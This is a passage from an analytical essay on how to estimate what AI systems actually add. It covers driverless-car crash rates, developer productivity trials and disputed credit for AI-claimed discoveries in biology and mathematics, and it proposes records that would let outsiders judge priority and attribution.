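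A correct crash rate per mile isn't enough to calculate how many injury crashes the service prevents, because some of its miles may not replace human driving. A million miles that replace human driving prevent about 3.1 injury crashes (3.77 − 0.67), while a million miles that nobody would otherwise have driven add 0.67. The service would cause more injury crashes than it prevented only if it drove more than about 5.6 miles in total for every human mile it replaced.

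None of these problems looks large enough to explain the whole difference. Waymo's cars very probably have far fewer injury crashes per mile on city streets than the human drivers around them, though the exact percentage is less certain. A ride-hailing company with both kinds of car could test this by randomly assigning each ride request to one kind or the other. At the rates above, 5 million miles in each group would produce about 19 injury crashes with human drivers and 3 with driverless cars, enough to detect a difference of this size.

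### Results that age within months

Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after finishing their laboratory sessions. METR's second trial took about as long from its start to its first report. Neither these two trials nor METR's first tested the models on sale in late 2026. Waymo's figure is also outdated, though less so, because it pools years of driving by successive versions of the software.

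The baseline of people working without AI also changes over time. In early 2025, working without AI was still familiar to most developers. By the end of the year, one of METR's participants compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If people get slower without AI because they are out of practice, AI's measured contribution grows even if the tools stay the same. The water plant whose staff had forgotten how to restart the automatic controls had the same problem.

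A company can keep its estimate current by running the trial indefinitely. If the support company randomly left 5% of its tickets to the ordinary routine, it would lose about 0.75 closures per 100 tickets (5% of the 15 that the agent adds). With 2,000 tickets a week, it would have 1,300 comparison tickets after three months, enough to estimate the closure rate without the agent to within about 3 points. Some staff would also stay in practice at closing tickets without the agent.

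## Discoveries credited to AI that drew on other people's work

A scientific discovery happens once, so there is no control group as there is in a trial of a support agent, which compares hundreds of tickets with hundreds of others. To estimate what an AI system added, an evaluator has to work out what people would have found without it, and when. That estimate has to account for earlier research, the choices of the people who ran the system, and rival teams close to the same result. People who want the credit also hold much of the evidence.

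### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

In Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, the company announced that its Claude models had "autonomously discovered" the system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists, it said, had given only high-level direction. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how they narrowed the search:

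1. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.
2. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems.
3. They wrote reports on 20 of these for people to read.

One of the 20 was a system that Anthropic calls ART. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind today's best-known gene-editing tool. Biologists already knew the reverse transcriptase, so the claim of novelty rests on the partner gene and repeats beside it. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that an infecting virus copies the repeats into separate RNA molecules, but nobody yet knows what ART does.

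Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had made the discovery first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mestre told the New York Times he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and that his team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published.

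Mestre later told CNN that the two groups had "essentially the same finding", the central claim of Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, but thought it more likely that people and existing knowledge had guided the search more than the word "autonomous" implies. Anthropic told the Times that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

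### Information, direction and timing

The dispute conflates three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the Copenhagen team's information reached the model. Anthropic denies that it did so through training or staff access, the two obvious routes, and outsiders can't check either denial.

Some evidence suggests that the agents didn't need a leak. Anthropic's technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites transcripts in which Claude spots the repeats while looking directly at the DNA. One agent wrote that it could see them "by eye". But the agents also had to decide which of 3,500 candidates deserved a report, and a model that had picked up a hint about these enzymes might have favoured them.

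An evaluator could ask the same model, without giving it any data, what lies next to these enzymes, much as Wang asked a trading model how shares had moved in 2022. The evaluator could also repeat the search with a model trained before the Copenhagen team noticed the repeats. If the older model found ART, that would suggest the discovery didn't require a leak, but if it failed, it might just be a weaker model.

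People partly chose the direction of the search. Yoon and colleagues picked reverse transcriptases as their test case, knowing that in bacteria these enzymes often come with a partner protein and nearby RNA genes, so the agents started in a promising area. According to Anthropic's announcement, its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny, however, reports that the technical report describes a search without human intervention followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". "Autonomous" therefore seems a fair description of the search but not of the whole project.

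The agents could be compared with an ordinary program here. Yoon and colleagues argue that such programs miss anything they weren't told to look for. But a program told to look for repeats beside every reverse transcriptase would probably have found the array too. If so, the agents' main contribution was noticing something nobody had asked about, which is a real skill but a narrower one than discovering an enzyme system.

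The third question is whether the finding would soon have appeared anyway. If Mestre's dates are right, it would have appeared when his team published. Other biologists were also close to the finding. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many in the field knew about "these systems", though that doesn't establish that they knew about the repeats.

This third answer doesn't depend on the other two. The agents could have found ART with no leak and little steering, and still have brought the discovery forward by only the months between their result and the Copenhagen team's. If the Copenhagen team had never published, even a search that benefited from a leak would have given other scientists something they would otherwise have lacked, though that would not make the leak acceptable.

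Another objection is that a pattern isn't yet a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, cites a biologist's widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the hard part is finding out what it does. If that is right, whoever finds out what ART does will deserve more credit than is now in dispute for finding it.

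### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

OpenAI had faced the same questions two weeks earlier. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that about 10,000 agents had worked largely autonomously on the problem for 88 hours.

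OpenAI started work on 1 September because of a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had made significant progress on Navier–Stokes but had not published it. Their work therefore influenced the choice of problem even if no agent ever saw it, because a rumour that somebody has solved a problem suggests that the problem is within reach.

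Buckmaster had also put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He accused nobody, but said he got no answer when he asked a second time about training. OpenAI first said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have had any influence. This stronger statement covers only those two months, but Buckmaster had been entering drafts throughout the project.

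Buckmaster in turn credited much of his own progress to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose ideas he and Alpöge had developed with the help of language models. Quanta Magazine traces the work back further, to a 2013 result about a simpler set of equations for fluid inside a cylinder. Any estimate of what OpenAI's agents added has to start from what this work had achieved by September 2026.

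### A correct proof with missing credits

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, agreed to examine it. The main risk with such a proof is that the computer has checked a different theorem from the one announced. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) therefore first compared the proof's definitions with the standard ones.

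On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish the result. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". Their statement does not name that work. They plan to recruit experts and review both correctness and the fairness of attribution.

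A proof can be correct and new and still depend on earlier ideas that its makers should have acknowledged. For someone deciding whether to run the system, its contribution is everything it added to get from the earlier work to the finished proof, because the earlier work already existed. A historian dividing credit for the theorem would also include the earlier researchers.

Checking a proof by computer doesn't help with attribution, because a formal proof lists the lemmas (intermediate results) it uses but not the papers the ideas came from. If an AI system proves a known lemma again from scratch, the proof looks more self-contained than it is. Doron-Arad and Mossel's theorem shows that credit rules that seem fair can encourage this by rewarding people for rebuilding what they could have reused.

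### Grading autonomy in mathematics

Google DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) proposes rating each AI-assisted result with a letter for autonomy and a number for novelty. The letter is H for mainly human work, C for collaboration or A for essentially autonomous work. The number runs from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). Separate ratings are sensible because a system can produce a trivial result entirely on its own.

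The number of discoveries credited to AI can change when somebody finds an older paper. This happened with the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom lists on a public website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published papers that already solved the problems, but it hadn't solved any itself. Bloom had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of the papers.

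In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for Erdős problem 281. A reader of the Erdős Problems website then noticed that the result followed from combining two older theorems, one of which Erdős helped prove in 1936. The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public record of AI work on these problems that separates solutions with no known predecessor from those for which a later search found one.

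Google DeepMind also ran its Gemini model on 700 of the problems marked open, and reported on 13 of them in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature, and Gemini's solutions to the other five seemed to be new. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without anyone realising.

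AI has also solved harder problems. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes how a plain query to a chatbot settled Erdős's unit-distance conjecture after 80 years, with a proof good enough for a top journal. That result would presumably earn an A and a high number, but the letter records how much people helped, not whether anyone else would have solved the problem.

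### Credit as time saved

Most discoveries would have come eventually, so a natural measure of contribution is how much sooner they came. If a result is worth v a year from the moment it is public, then

contribution = v × (expected date without the system − actual date).

Getting a result two years early is worth two years of its use, not everything people will ever do with it. Suppose a laboratory method saves $10 million a year. Getting it two years early is then worth $20 million.

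| When people would otherwise have found it | Expected years gained | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| In a month | 0.08 | $0.8 million |
| In two years | 2 | $20 million |
| Probably in two years, but with a 10% chance of 30 years | 4.8 | $48 million |

In the last row, the small chance of a long wait accounts for 3 of the 4.8 years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the chance that everyone else would have missed the result for decades, which nobody can measure well.

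The size of the contribution also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Without any AI, the unit-distance conjecture might have stayed open for decades more, but if only OpenAI's model had been missing, another company's might have settled it within months. If several companies are that close together, each has brought the result forward by only months, although AI as a whole has brought it forward by decades. This is another case of overdetermination, and a company's contribution should not be confused with that of AI as a whole.

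People who have worked on a problem can provide some evidence about what would have happened without the AI's contribution. OpenAI's models solved a problem about how quickly players who share quantum entanglement lose their advantage when they play many copies of a game at once. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he proved a weaker version in 2016 and always meant to return to it. A month before the solution was announced, he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem, and it made little progress. This informal control run suggests that the public model of the time, with one expert's prompting, would not have produced the result that month, but a single attempt can't show how much later the result would have come.

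Yuen also recalls how much mathematics he learned from working on the problem. The formula doesn't account for this learning or for priority, which a doctoral student loses when somebody else announces their unpublished result, even if science as a whole gains a few months.

### Records that would let an outsider judge

For the enzyme dispute, the most useful evidence would be every prompt, including discarded drafts, and the transcript of every session. An outsider would also need to know about searches that found nothing. If Anthropic's scientists tried ten enzyme families and announced the one that worked, the choice of which to announce was a human contribution. Google DeepMind proposes "human-AI interaction cards", which set out the important exchanges between people and model. The cards would show how people steered the model, though whoever writes a card chooses what to include.

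To check for a leak, an independent auditor would need to know which data went into training and when, then compare those dates with the dates of Mestre's drafts. His private Claude account holds drafts of his dissertation, so Anthropic's servers may contain dated copies that support his version of events, if he agrees to let someone look. Researchers who want protection without publishing early can post a cryptographic hash of a draft, which is a short code calculated from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but they can later use it to prove that the file existed when they posted the hash.

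A literature search should include a log of what the system looked up while working and a fresh search afterwards by specialists who would recognise the same idea under another name. The specialists' search takes time. Douglas and colleagues argue for a short, fixed delay before releasing results entrusted to a group like theirs, so that an assessment can be published with the proof. They think the physics community should decide on such a policy, and until it does, they will release material without delay and mark it as unassessed.
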